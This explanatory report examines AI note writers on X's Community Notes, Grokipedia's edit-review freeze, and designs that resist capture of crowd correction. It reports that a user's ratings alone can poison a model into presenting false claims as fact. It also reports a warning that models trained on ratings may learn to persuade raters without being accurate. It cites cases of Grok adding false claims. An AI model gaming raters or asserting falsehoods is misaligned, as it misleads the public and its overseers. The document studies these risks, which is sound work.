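In the autumn, Miller and colleagues at X published a paper describing the Community Writer, an AI system they called the interface's largest client. The paper, the released code and a thread by the engineer Jay Baxter showed that X operated the accounts behind most published notes. DiResta (2026), writing in *Briefing* with two Indicator journalists, reported that six accounts running the Community Writer produced more than 90% of all AI notes in September and 55% of all notes rated Helpful, whether written by AI or humans.

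### How the Community Writer works

The Community Writer first selects posts using a model trained on past outcomes. The model predicts whether a post will receive a Helpful note, based on the post's text, its author's history and how many people are viewing and sharing it. In June, the model let through only 17% of the posts in the XXL feed.

Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes. Grok 4.20 is a general model that works from detailed instructions, and CN Grok has been trained further on Community Notes data. Either can decline to write a note if the post needs no correction or the evidence is too weak. Other models look for reasons to reject the drafts. One predicts how raters will respond, another compares the draft with notes that recently succeeded or failed, and a third checks screenshots of the sources against any images or video in the post. After a note is submitted,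 the system checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after as few as three ratings.

By DiResta's count, this process produced about 240,000 drafts in June, of which about 3,600 became Helpful notes. Miller and colleagues' figures imply that about 40,000 of the drafts reached raters, or roughly 1,400 a day. That is nearly three times the daily limit for one account, so a system of this size needs several accounts.

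Over those four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the Helpful ones. Its Helpful notes received 55% of all Helpful-note views, but its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. It therefore produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating as everyone else combined.

This efficiency doesn't mean that the notes are four times as good, because the Community Writer avoids posts that are unlikely to get a Helpful note, and deleted notes stop using up ratings. DiResta calculates that about 9% of the notes from X's accounts become Helpful when deleted notes are included, a rate similar to that of other leading bots and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers. Among notes that had enough ratings or had been deleted, Miller and colleagues find a slightly higher success rate than for other AI accounts, but they acknowledge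 that they didn't control for differences in cost or in the feeds each writer used.

The hit rate gives every AI writer a reason to avoid divisive subjects. A true note that splits the two camps and stays at "Needs More Ratings" counts toward the total once it has ten ratings, but not toward the Helpful count. An operator who writes many such notes will lose quota to one who sticks to fake videos and scams. The Community Writer's first model automatically favors the less divisive subjects, because it learns which posts have received Helpful notes in the past.

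### Equal rules and unequal resources

X's defence is that it has no special power over the outcome. The Community Writer is subject to the same admission checks and quotas as other AI accounts and uses only the public interface. People rate its notes under the same scoring rules, and anyone can inspect or copy its code. Li, De and colleagues, some of them X staff, had promised in their 2025 proposal, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, that outside developers' notes would compete "on a level playing field".

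Even if the rules are the same for everyone, outside developers face higher costs than X does. DiResta points out that outsiders have to pay to use Grok or to retrieve posts from X, which are among the sources that notes cite most often, while X's engineers can do both for free. DiResta (2026) learned this by running a bot, and reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that many government websites block automated visitors and that election officials often explain an incident only on social media. Without paid access, the bot had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeated the information elsewhere. Another independent developer, who writes as nathanpmyoung, expected to have to raise money to continue, according to *World's First AI Community Note*.

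X's terms also prohibit developers from using its interfaces or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model, meaning a large general-purpose model such as Grok. X itself trained Grok further on Community Notes data to make both CN Grok and the model that predicts raters' responses. Outsiders can copy the Community Writer's code, but they apparently can't do this further training with the posts that X supplies.

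In June, 95% of other AI writers' notes came from the two smallest feeds, while more than half of the Community Writer's notes came from the two largest. When the Community Writer and another AI account both had a note on a post, the Community Writer's came first 95% of the time.

X's strongest argument is that the public now sees many more corrections. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer joined, and 20 September 2026. They also report that no human had proposed a note on 42% of posts with a Helpful note. They take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that nobody would have written one anyway, or that the AI note discouraged someone from writing one.

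A rough calculation from the growth figure suggests that contributors other than X now account for fewer displayed notes than before, even though the total has grown. If X displayed 100 new notes a day before the change, it now displays 186. X's accounts, at 55%, would have written about 102 of them, leaving 84 for everyone else, including other AI operators. That is about a sixth fewer than before. The two percentages cover slightly different periods, and the number of human authors was already falling in 2025, so this doesn't show that X's accounts drove people away. But the programme does seem to have become more dependent on X than the growth in notes alone would indicate.

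DiResta argues that X has reclaimed much of the power that Community Notes was supposed to give to users. X already controlled membership and scoring, and it now also sets the quotas and feeds for AI writers and runs the largest one. If it switched its accounts off, about half of the visible notes would stop appearing until others filled the gap. But the evidence does not show that X has captured the system. Raters leave about nine in ten of the Community Writer's notes unpublished, and 30% of posts with a Helpful note have no AI note, so others can still get corrections published without X's help. Nobody has shown that X's accounts favour a political side or write worse notes than competing people and bots.

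### How AI notes compare with human ones

The best evidence on quality comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026, using Grok for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for writing. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

A smaller share of the AI's notes became Helpful (13%, compared with 18% of human notes), but this may be partly because they came later and received fewer ratings. The AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The typical AI note received 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, and notes with fewer ratings tend to get lower scores.

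Li and Bakker also compared individual ratings on X's scale from 0 to 1. After adjusting for differences between raters and between notes, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among raters in the political centre and on the left, but only about 0.01 higher among raters on the right. The study's claim that AI notes did better across the political spectrum is correct on average, but the gain was much smaller among the raters whose agreement is hardest to get.

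In a stricter comparison, Li and Bakker kept only people who had rated every note on a post, then recalculated the notes' scores. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference in how many became Helpful was not significant. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time, rated the AI note higher 16% of the time, and rated the human note higher 13% of the time. Raters therefore found the AI writer at least as good as the human contributors, and probably slightly better.

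*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from the American think tank R Street Institute, covers more AI accounts but makes a less careful comparison. Of 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, 18.0% became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. AI accounts needed about 304 ratings for each Helpful note, while humans needed 908. But AI accounts work from posts that users have already flagged, whereas people can write about anything, including posts that hardly anyone sees. People also used almost a fifth of their notes to say that a post was not misleading, which AI accounts cannot do.

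R Street recommends directing raters towards writers whose notes are usually rated Helpful once they receive a verdict. It estimates that this could nearly double the number of Helpful AI notes, assuming that notes with few ratings are as good as those with many. That assumption may be too generous, because raters can skip notes they don't think are worth rating. R Street also warned that a few anonymous operators could introduce a consistent bias. Its recommendation would increase that risk by sending even more ratings to established accounts, and X's accounts would now probably benefit most.

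Both studies found that AI writers often correct things that need no correction, such as jokes or opinions that they take literally. In Li and Bakker's comparison of notes on the same posts, critics of an AI note said it wasn't needed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for human notes, but they were less likely to call an AI note biased or poorly sourced. The AI's better sourcing depends partly on news agencies and professional fact-checkers, which its notes often cite. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* saw AI note writers as a support for their profession, not a replacement.

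Neither study systematically checked whether the notes were true, so their results measure raters' approval. CJR found several false AI notes that raters had kept from the public, including one that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second presidency. In October 2025, zesty walnut grackle proposed a note falsely claiming that a new video of a Boston protest was from 2017. The note never became Helpful, but screenshots of it still spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted.

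### Models that learn from past ratings

Raters influence AI notes before they are written as well as after, because operators can train models on earlier ratings. Li and colleagues proposed a method of doing this called reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft. The system combines these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, which is iₙ in X's formula, and trains another model to write notes that score higher.

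The Community Writer uses ratings in several ways. CN Grok learned from what people had found helpful, another model learned to predict which drafts would succeed, and a third compares each draft with up to 200 recent notes and their outcomes. X presents this as a way for the community to guide the AI.

About a fifth of raters give four-fifths of all ratings (Nudo et al.), so a model trained to predict a typical rating will mostly learn the preferences of that fifth and write more notes of the kind they like. If those notes succeed, the account's quota rises, allowing it to write still more of them, and the notes become examples for the next round of training. People who prefer other kinds of notes may rate less often, so the next set of ratings would reflect an even narrower range of preferences.

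Training a model on the bridging score rather than individual ratings would limit this effect but would not remove preferences that the busiest raters in both camps share. If they all favour short notes with a link to a news agency, a model will learn to write them, even if occasional raters would understand a longer explanation better. Li and colleagues warn that AI notes may converge on a bland style, and that models could learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate. They suggest rewarding models for trying new approaches as well as for high scores.

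No published study appears to have tested whether this loop exists. Li and colleagues describe the risks but don't test them, and Li and Bakker did not train their writer on ratings. Miller and colleagues show that the Community Writer's notes succeed, but they don't show whose preferences its models have learned.

X could test part of the idea with notes it already has. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit a Grok 4.20 note alongside the one from CN Grok, the version with extra training on Community Notes data. If that training mainly made CN Grok better at matching the preferences of the busiest raters, its advantage over Grok 4.20 should be larger among them than among occasional raters. Both notes must pass a filter also trained on past ratings, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. Independent fact-checkers could examine the same pairs to see whether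 the extra training made the notes more accurate or only more popular.

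## How crowds correct AI drafts and answers

Contributors can approve or reject an AI note writer's submissions, but they can't ask it for changes. Collaborative notes, which X introduced in February 2026, let contributors request changes from the AI. De and colleagues collected every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026 (19,146 versions on 10,600 posts), along with all 211,850 ratings and suggestions people had given them.

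### How a collaborative note changes

The process starts when a top writer flags a post. The system gathers the post, its comments, any images or video, and any existing notes. Grok then drafts a note. Automated checks discard the draft if it isn't in English, contains spam, has an unusual style or gets a low accuracy estimate from a language model. The system can retry up to ten times.

Contributors rate the draft as they would any other note, and can also write suggestions. Grok replaces a Not Helpful draft fairly readily, but rarely changes a Helpful one unless it is inaccurate. Before issuing a revision, the system checks whether the story has changed, selects which suggestions to adopt, and checks whether the new text differs enough from the old. It then notifies contributors whether it adopted their suggestions. The revision counts as a new note, so it needs its own ratings.

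### Which suggestions Grok adopts

People made 10,458 suggestions, about one for every twenty pieces of feedback. About 40% disputed a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note under the programme's policies, and 16% asked for more context. The rest criticised sources, gave moral or personal opinions, objected to the use of AI or proposed changes to the wording. Almost half of all suggestions had no link and no checkable claim.

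Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the changes to wording, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the opinions. Vague suggestions were more than twice as likely to fail as specific ones. A sensible human editor would do roughly the same. But De and colleagues measured adoption by giving Grok both versions of the text and asking it, with a prompt from X's own system, whether the new one reflected the suggestion. If Grok is bad at recognising why a text changed, these percentages will be wrong.

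The final versions scored significantly higher for helpfulness than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. In a regression on 285 revisions in which Grok adopted at least one suggestion, adopting a challenge to a claim was associated with an extra gain of 0.085 in the helpfulness score, enough to lift a note from 0.33 to just above X's threshold of 0.4. Adopting a comment on policy was associated with almost the same gain, although Grok rarely does so. Including a link made no detectable difference.

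De and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes the notes more helpful, but some of the improvement could be due to chance. Grok is more likely to revise a draft with bad ratings, and a score based on five or six ratings may be low through bad luck. The next version would then tend to score higher even if the text were no better. The drafts with the lowest scores improved most, which fits both this explanation and the researchers' own, that weak drafts have more room to improve. Comparing the ratings of people who judged both versions would help separate the two explanations.

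### Few drafts reach the public

Collaborative notes rarely appear under a post, even after revision. The table compares them with other notes from the same period.

| Type of note | Became Helpful | Average number of raters | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 25.7 | 5 |
| Written by AI accounts | 14.1% | 33.1 | 12 |
| Written by people | 9.0% | 75.6 | 23 |

If the 1.8% rate counts every version separately, it understates how well collaborative notes do, because a draft that succeeds on its third version also counts as two failures. But even if each of the roughly 345 successes was on a different post, only about 3% of the 10,600 posts got a Helpful collaborative note.

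The main obstacle seems to be a lack of raters. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all versions, and a note usually needs about ten. Revision makes this worse, because only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and 22% rated the fifth. If eight people rate the first draft, about three will return, and the improved version will need seven new raters to reach ten.

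The posts that receive collaborative notes may also be harder to correct, or less interesting to raters. Nobody had proposed any other kind of note on 76.5% of them. About two-thirds of the collaborative notes that became Helpful were the only Helpful note on their post, so the few that succeed mostly add corrections the public would not otherwise have seen.

### Who can influence a draft

Only top writers, a small minority of authors, can start a collaborative note. The English-only check also excludes notes in Japanese, although Japanese authors are among the most successful on Community Notes.

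The people who rate the drafts are mostly veterans. About 83% have already earned the right to write notes, and on average the raters gave their first rating 984 days earlier, compared with 908 days for people who rated other notes. So far, collaborative notes have mainly given experienced contributors another way to take part, although they might have attracted beginners because suggesting a change is easier than writing a note.

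Grok has the most direct control over the text because it writes the draft and decides which criticisms of it to accept. Contributors whose suggestions it rejects can still vote the draft down, which makes a replacement more likely. Most of them can also write a rival note, but newcomers without writing rights can only vote. To find out whether Grok blocks good corrections, independent reviewers would have to examine the suggestions it rejected, which De and colleagues did not do.

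### Correcting Grok's public replies

Grok's public replies on X have no draft stage, but each reply is a post, so a contributor can propose a note on it. The note corrects only that reply, and Grok may give the same wrong answer to the next person who asks.

No published study appears to have counted the community notes on Grok's replies. The closest evidence is about the posts that people ask Grok to check. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 of them and found that only 7,745 (11.2%) had received any requests for a community note, with an average of about nine requests each. On most of the others, Grok's answer may have been the only check readers saw, unless a contributor wrote a note without a request.

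The company behind Grok can also change its answers for reasons other than accuracy. A New York Times analysis found that Elon Musk had manipulated Grok's responses case by case, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

### Grokipedia's suggestion queue

Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Readers can't edit it, but they can highlight a passage, click "Suggest Edit", summarise the change and add sources, according to The Verge's article *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*. Grok then approves or rejects the suggestion.

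In the first four weeks, 4,506 accounts proposed 13,116 edits to 4,730 Grokipedia pages, according to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026). Early decisions typically took about three minutes, much less time than a Wikipedia dispute, but they were unpredictable. The Verge reports that Grok rejected one suggestion and accepted a similar one with different wording. Impact of Social Sciences' *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025) contrasts Grok's undisclosed criteria with Wikipedia's clear rules, public edit histories and discussion pages. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes that the review process has also changed repeatedly since launch.

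Grok soon began to make most of the suggestions itself. An analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which CJR published in February 2026, found that more than three-quarters came from Grok. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions, slightly less than the 70% it accepted from people, but those rates don't show whether its decisions were right. The day after a batch of files about Jeffrey Epstein was released, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned Musk, although the new batch mentioned him several times.

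A very small group of people made a large share of the human suggestions on Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. Automated accounts made 57.8% of the suggestions. Thirteen people made 42.6% of the rest, nearly 40,000 suggestions, while more than half of all contributors made only one. The busiest of the 13 proposed over 8,000 corrections to about 4,000 pages. These 13 people could influence which errors Grok considered, but none could approve a change or block someone else's.

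### When the reviews stopped

Around 24 April 2026, Grokipedia stopped deciding on users' suggestions without announcing it. DiResta and Robertson found no decisions in the next three months and 13,002 suggestions still marked "in review". They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found that none of the text had changed. The SpaceX entry still did not mention that the company had gone public in June, although several users had suggested adding this easily verified fact.

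The backlog seems too large for the rate of new suggestions. The pages in the sample received about 216 suggestions a week after the freeze, which would total only about 3,200 by early August. Either many suggestions were already waiting in April or the two figures cover different sets of pages.

DiResta and Robertson rule out a flood of spam as the cause because 97% of submissions were tagged as factual updates, and Grok had been approving 76.5% of these before it stopped. The tag describes the type of change, not its quality, but the approval rate suggests that most of the submissions were usable.

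That approval rate may be too low, because the log had changed. Grokipedia links each suggestion to the passage that the reader highlighted. A mass rewrite in March apparently broke many of these links, and suggestions that Grok had accepted then appeared in the log as rejected. For example, ten edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales were originally listed as approved. Nine were later listed as rejected, although their content seemed to be in the article. On Wikipedia, a later rewrite doesn't change the record of earlier edits, so anyone can still check what an editor added and who removed it.

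xAI blocked every correction during the freeze by not processing any. People with good evidence had no way to overturn this, and some articles became out of date. In that sense, the case meets the conditions for capture. But the freeze affected a second-division football club as well as politicians, so there is no sign that xAI was protecting particular claims. Contributors complained on Reddit and X, and one said that a member of xAI's team had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end. By 30 September, Grok was checking some entries and processing suggestions again, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

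### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Most chatbot answers are private, so other people can't correct them. If a chatbot gives a reader the wrong year for the factory's closure, the reader can point out the mistake and the chatbot may give the right year, but this usually affects only that conversation. The next person who asks may get the wrong year again. On Wikipedia, everyone would see the correction, the old version would stay in the page's history, and anyone who disagreed could challenge the change.

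The reader can also click a thumbs-down button. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) explains that many AI companies collect these ratings from ordinary users as well as paid workers, and periodically use them to train their models. Each training example consists of the question, the model's answer and the rating. Training makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely, while limiting how much the model changes overall. The companies then release the updated model to everyone, including people who never rated anything.

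One common method does this by minimising the following quantity, called the loss, averaged over all the rated answers:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term r is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's new probability of giving the answer to its old one, and it measures how much training has changed that probability. The baseline z reflects how far the model has changed in general, β sets how strongly the ratings count, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

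Suppose β is 1 and z is 0. Before training, r is 0 and the loss is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of an answer with a thumbs-up, r becomes 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.33. If the answer had a thumbs-down, doubling its probability would raise the loss to 0.67, while halving it would lower the loss to 0.33.

A thumbs-down can therefore make the wrong year less likely, but it doesn't supply the right year. Unlike Community Notes' formula, this one also has no term for the rater's viewpoint or past accuracy, so ten ratings from people who share one opinion count as much as ten from people who usually disagree. A company could filter or weight the ratings before training, but users generally can't see whether it does.

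Hillel and colleagues tested whether one person could abuse this kind of feedback. They simulated a user with no special access, who could only write prompts and rate the model's answers, and mixed that user's ratings with ordinary ones. A few hundred interactions were enough to train the model to present false claims as fact, even in contexts very different from those the user had rated. The model's performance on standard tests hardly changed, so a company that relied on them might not notice the problem.

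The researchers also tried the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-5, but they tested the effect of training on ratings only in two small open models with about seven billion parameters each. In one of the main tests, malicious ratings made up a tenth of the 2,000 training examples, a share that no single user could supply to a chatbot with millions of users. But Hillel and colleagues cite research by Souly and colleagues which found that the number of malicious examples in a model's training data matters more than their share. If the same is true of ratings, a larger crowd of honest users would offer less protection than one might expect.

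Damage of this kind would also be hard to undo. If a model learns a false claim from ratings, users can't look up who introduced it and when, or revert it, as they can with a false sentence on Wikipedia. They also can't tell whether the claim came from other users, the original training data or a random mistake.

### From a captured source to an AI answer

A small group can also influence AI answers without rating any of them, by controlling a source that the models use. Models learn from large collections of text, which often include Wikipedia. If an article is wrong when a company collects its training data, the model may learn the error, and correcting the article later won't change the model until the company trains it again. A system that uses retrieval searches for relevant pages when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them, so both corrections and new errors in a source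 can reach new answers quickly.

The Croatian Wikipedia would be a good test of how capture affects training, because its administrators kept distinctive errors in place for years. Researchers could ask models questions in Croatian and check the answers for claims that appeared in that edition but not in reliable sources. No published study appears to have traced errors from a captured article into AI answers in this way.

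Copies make errors harder to remove. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Grokipedia often took its articles almost entirely from Wikipedia. Suppose Grokipedia copied the article on the factory while a possessive editor was still defending the wrong closing year. Even if the reader who wants to correct it later won the argument on Wikipedia, the wrong year would stay on Grokipedia until Grok accepted the correction too. Before Wikipedia was corrected, a chatbot that found both pages would seem to have two sources for the wrong year, although one was copied from the other.

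Other companies' chatbots cite Grokipedia, though far less often than Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson point to a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for studying web searches, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. The count doesn't show how many of the cited entries contained errors or whether the chatbots repeated them. But Grokipedia stopped processing corrections the following month, so for about five months, readers who found an error in one of those entries had no working way to get it fixed on Grokipedia.

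## Which designs resist capture

A design that restrains one kind of gatekeeper may do nothing about another. The Croatian Wikipedia's gatekeepers were a few administrators, while Grokipedia's was the company that stopped processing suggestions. Most designs also take up volunteers' time or delay corrections, and researchers have tested only a few of these designs.

### Drawing raters at random

An organised group of raters depends on choosing what it rates. Random assignment removes that choice because the platform decides who judges each correction.

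Suppose a faction makes up 5% of raters and 15 people judge each correction. Eight seats give the faction a majority. If a correction needs 12 approvals, four seats are enough to block it. The chance that the faction fills exactly k seats is

C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ

p is the faction's share of the people who might fill a seat, and C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k seats out of 15. Adding the results for k from 8 to 15 gives the chance that the faction holds a majority, and adding those from 4 to 15 gives the chance that it holds enough seats to block.

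When raters choose their own items, p depends on who turns up. Five of every 100 raters belong to the faction. If they are 20 times as likely as the others to turn up for a correction they care about, they count for as much as 100 ordinary raters against the remaining 95, and so make up 100 ÷ 195, or 51%, of those present.

| Members' likelihood of turning up | Faction's share of those present | Chance of a majority | Chance of a block |
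|---|---|---|---|
| Same as others (random draw) | 5% | 0.00002% | 0.5% |
| 5 times as likely | 21% | 0.6% | 38% |
| 20 times as likely | 51% | 54% | 99% |

A factor of 20 is not extreme. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) reports that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes. But the five accounts that protected Conservative posts during the 2024 British election voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts.

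The calculation assumes a large pool of raters, one account per person, and faction members who always vote together. It also assumes that everyone drawn takes part, which is the hardest condition to meet. If people can decline a random invitation and faction members are 20 times as likely to accept, the faction is back at 51%. To prevent this, people would have to agree to judge an item before seeing it, and the platform would have to hold their seats open for a while instead of giving them to whoever responds first.

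Random assignment protects less well against large factions. A faction with 20% of the raters would fill at least four of the 15 seats, enough to block a correction, 35% of the time. Requiring 12 approvals also blocks some corrections that no faction opposes. If a quarter of all raters sincerely reject a correction, it will fail 54% of the time. A platform could require fewer approvals, or draw raters from both camps and apply a bridging rule to their ratings.

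A random panel will often lack expertise. If 2% of raters know a subject well, a panel of 15 has only a 26% chance of including even one of them. The panel may also be slow to fill, because if one in ten people accepts an invitation, the platform has to invite about 150.

The total workload looks manageable on X. Miller and colleagues' figures for June 2026 imply about 98,000 proposed notes in four weeks, so 15 judgements of each would come to about 1.5 million. The data Goyal and colleagues used contain 45 million ratings from six months of 2024, or 7.5 million a month. If raters were still that active, assigning one in every five ratings would be enough.

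X already uses part of this idea. It compares a note's score with its score among randomly sampled raters, but only to hold back notes that the sample likes much less. To counter blocking, it could also restore notes that the sample approves but self-selected raters have voted down. X designed its "Needs Your Help" tab to bring raters with different perspectives to each note. The tab shows contributors ten posts at a time, but they still choose what to rate.

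Some indirect evidence suggests that random assignment would help. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the share of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of their targets ranged from 5% to 19%. The system resisted suppression best when raters were not polarised and chose which notes to rate regardless of slant. Random assignment would stop raters from choosing notes by slant, but it would not make them less polarised.

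Goyal and colleagues also cite research showing that politically balanced groups of laypeople can identify misinformation about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on fact-checking by non-experts, notes that academic researchers already widely use crowds for fact-checking. The accuracy findings suggest that a balanced panel can judge well, but a fair test of resistance to capture would need a faction trying to control the outcome.

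### Limiting the busiest raters

Nudo and colleagues suggest capping individual activity or giving hyperactive raters less weight, but leave both ideas for future research. One way to reduce the weight would be to make a person's total influence proportional to the square root of their number of ratings. Someone with 10,000 ratings would then have ten times the influence of someone with 100, instead of a hundred times.

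This rule would reward people for splitting their activity between accounts. Someone who spread 10,000 ratings across 100 accounts would have ten times as much influence as they would with one account. Any cap therefore depends on knowing that each account belongs to a different person. Li and colleagues suggest checking this with methods that preserve raters' privacy. X's detection of coordinated raters has a similar purpose. Social Media Today interprets this as X treating coordinated ratings as if they came from one user.

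A cap would probably also block some good corrections that depend on the busiest raters. It would do little against a group that is active only occasionally. Two of the five accounts in the British case rated notes almost entirely during the election.

### Weighting raters by their judgement

Goyal and colleagues propose weighting raters by how well they judge notes, however many they rate. X already ignores people who disagree with the final outcomes too often, but everyone who passes that filter has equal influence on a note's helpfulness score. The new method adds one number for each rater, ρᵤ, to X's formula:

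predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The method first subtracts the part of each rating that comes from the rater's leniency and viewpoint. It then checks how closely the remainder follows the estimated helpfulness of the notes. Each rater's ρᵤ starts at 1. It rises for people whose ratings follow helpfulness closely and falls for people who vote with their camp, rate at random or approve everything. The algorithm alternates between estimating the notes' helpfulness and updating each rater's ρᵤ, because each depends on the other.

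Suppose ten honest raters' adjusted ratings of a note average 0.6, and five attackers reject it with adjusted ratings of −0.17 each. With equal weights, and ignoring regularisation, the note scores (6 − 0.85) ÷ 15, or 0.34. This is below X's threshold of 0.4, so the note stays hidden. If the attackers' ρᵤ is 0.48 and the honest raters keep a weight of 1, the new method multiplies the attackers' ratings by 0.48 and divides the total by the sum of the squared weights. The score becomes (6 − 0.41) ÷ 11.15, or 0.50, which is above the threshold.

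In one test, attackers received weights of about this size. Goyal and colleagues replaced the ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 active raters in real data with partisan, random or always-favourable ones. Those raters' average weight fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, while honest raters' stayed at 1 or slightly above.

The method did less well against targeted attacks. The researchers formed 100 groups of real accounts from the same camp, each account with at least 50 past ratings, and had every group vote down well-rated notes from the other side. The new method reduced the average squared change in the targets' scores by 8% when groups had ten members and ten targets, and by 39% when they had 40 of each. This means the typical change in a score shrank by only about 4% and 22%. The method helps least against a small group with a few targets, because ten dishonest ratings barely damage a reputation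 built on 50 or more honest ones. The documented campaigns fit this pattern.

It may also speed up decisions. The new method needed only about 15 ratings to reach the accuracy that the present algorithm reaches after 20. But the researchers compared each method with its own later estimates, so a method that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also do well. They therefore ran a second test on synthetic data, where they knew each note's true helpfulness. With 30% bad raters, the new method's average squared error was about a quarter lower than the present algorithm's.

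A simpler scheme would give the most weight to raters whose votes the model predicts best. Goyal and colleagues found that this favours extreme partisans, because their votes are easy to predict. Their own method has almost no such bias, but it could still reward conformity. They reply that an expert who spots a flaw others miss will gain weight once later ratings agree. If the other raters never agree, however, the expert loses influence because of a correct rating.

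The starting weight matters too. Starting newcomers at 0 would make them earn their influence and make fake accounts less useful, but it would also give established raters more control. Goyal and colleagues chose 1. X has not adopted their method.

### Alarms for suppressed corrections

Truong and colleagues suggest treating a drop in the publication rate of one side's notes as a warning of a coordinated campaign against them. In their simulations, the rate for targeted notes fell from about 20% to about 1% once coordinated bad raters exceeded 20% of all raters, while other notes appeared slightly more often than before.

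This would detect mass suppression but not a small campaign. Suppose one side proposes 1,000 notes a week and about 100 normally become Helpful. Chance alone would move that number by about nine in a typical week. A fall to 50 would be easy to notice, but if only ten notes were hidden, the drop would look like normal variation.

The alarm also requires knowing which side each note is on. X's algorithm estimates this from the same ratings that attackers distort, and Truong and colleagues found that the estimates can be inaccurate. They call for an outside way of classifying notes. Even with correct labels, a drop could come from worse notes or a divisive election, so an alarm should trigger a check by randomly chosen raters rather than an automatic change to scores.

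A sudden burst of ratings on one note would be a more local warning. In March 2025, X added such bursts to the signs it uses to predict whether a note will soon lose Helpful status. It delays every note by at least 30 minutes, and doubtful ones by up to three hours, to collect more ratings. The delay prevents some hasty publications but makes good notes appear later, and it doesn't protect them from being voted down. X could protect displayed notes by keeping them up during a burst of rejections until randomly chosen raters have judged them, though bad notes would also stay up longer.

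Truong and colleagues also suggest filtering out raters who undervalue published notes. In the earlier example, the bad rater who voted down all 30 notes matched 60% of the outcomes but none of the 12 Helpful ones. The new filter would catch this rater more easily, unless the campaign had already hidden all 12.

### A second review before a newcomer's work is rejected

On Wikipedia, one possessive editor can remove a newcomer's work without anyone else's agreement. Wikipedia could require a second editor, chosen at random from those who have not worked on the article, to approve the removal of any newcomer's sourced edit. Newcomers can already ask for a third opinion, but only if they know the procedure exists.

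Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of good edits and correctly rejects 90% of bad ones. If two independent reviewers must agree before an edit is removed, they wrongly remove only 4% of good edits, but the share of bad edits that survive rises from 10% to 19%. The design would therefore need exemptions for vandalism, copyright violations and harmful claims about living people. It would also need many reviewers from a community that already struggles to staff its appeals. If the second reviewer is an ally who always agrees with the first, the error rates are the same as with one reviewer. Experiments with friendlier messages and mentors don't test this design, because the messages and mentoring come after a rejection and leave it in place.

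An equivalent on Community Notes would take much less work. X could guarantee every author's first note 15 ratings from randomly chosen people. The sustainability study's sample contained about 4,500 first notes a month, so this would take about 67,000 ratings, less than 1% of the monthly total in the 2024 data. A newcomer's note would no longer fail simply because nobody looked at it, though raters would be no fairer.

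### Limits on one operator and disclosure

X's quotas apply to each automated account, so an operator can increase its output by running several. A limit on each operator would be stricter, but could remove many useful corrections. X's own accounts wrote 52 of every 100 Helpful notes in June 2026. If X could write no more than 25% of Helpful notes and nobody else wrote more, it could contribute only 16 alongside the other 48, and the total would fall from 100 to 64.

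Helping competitors would harm readers less. X could give outside developers free access to the posts and AI models that its own engineers use, or let promising new accounts use the larger feeds sooner. If these competitors then wrote more successful notes, X's share would fall without anyone removing corrections.

Either kind of limit requires disclosure. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that AI writers are hard to separate for comparison, partly because one writer may use several accounts. Raters see purple text identifying a note as AI-generated, but it doesn't name the operator. X's published code lists the accounts that have run its Community Writer. Outside developers don't have to disclose theirs, and the Columbia Journalism Review reports that X can't see how they build their bots.

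Disclosure would have prevented Indicator's mistake in May 2026, when it attributed X's own accounts to hobbyists and researchers. Disclosure need not expose volunteers, who may have good reasons to correct powerful people anonymously. All the automated accounts run by one operator could show the same name, and the platform could privately verify who the operator is.

### Open data and outside review

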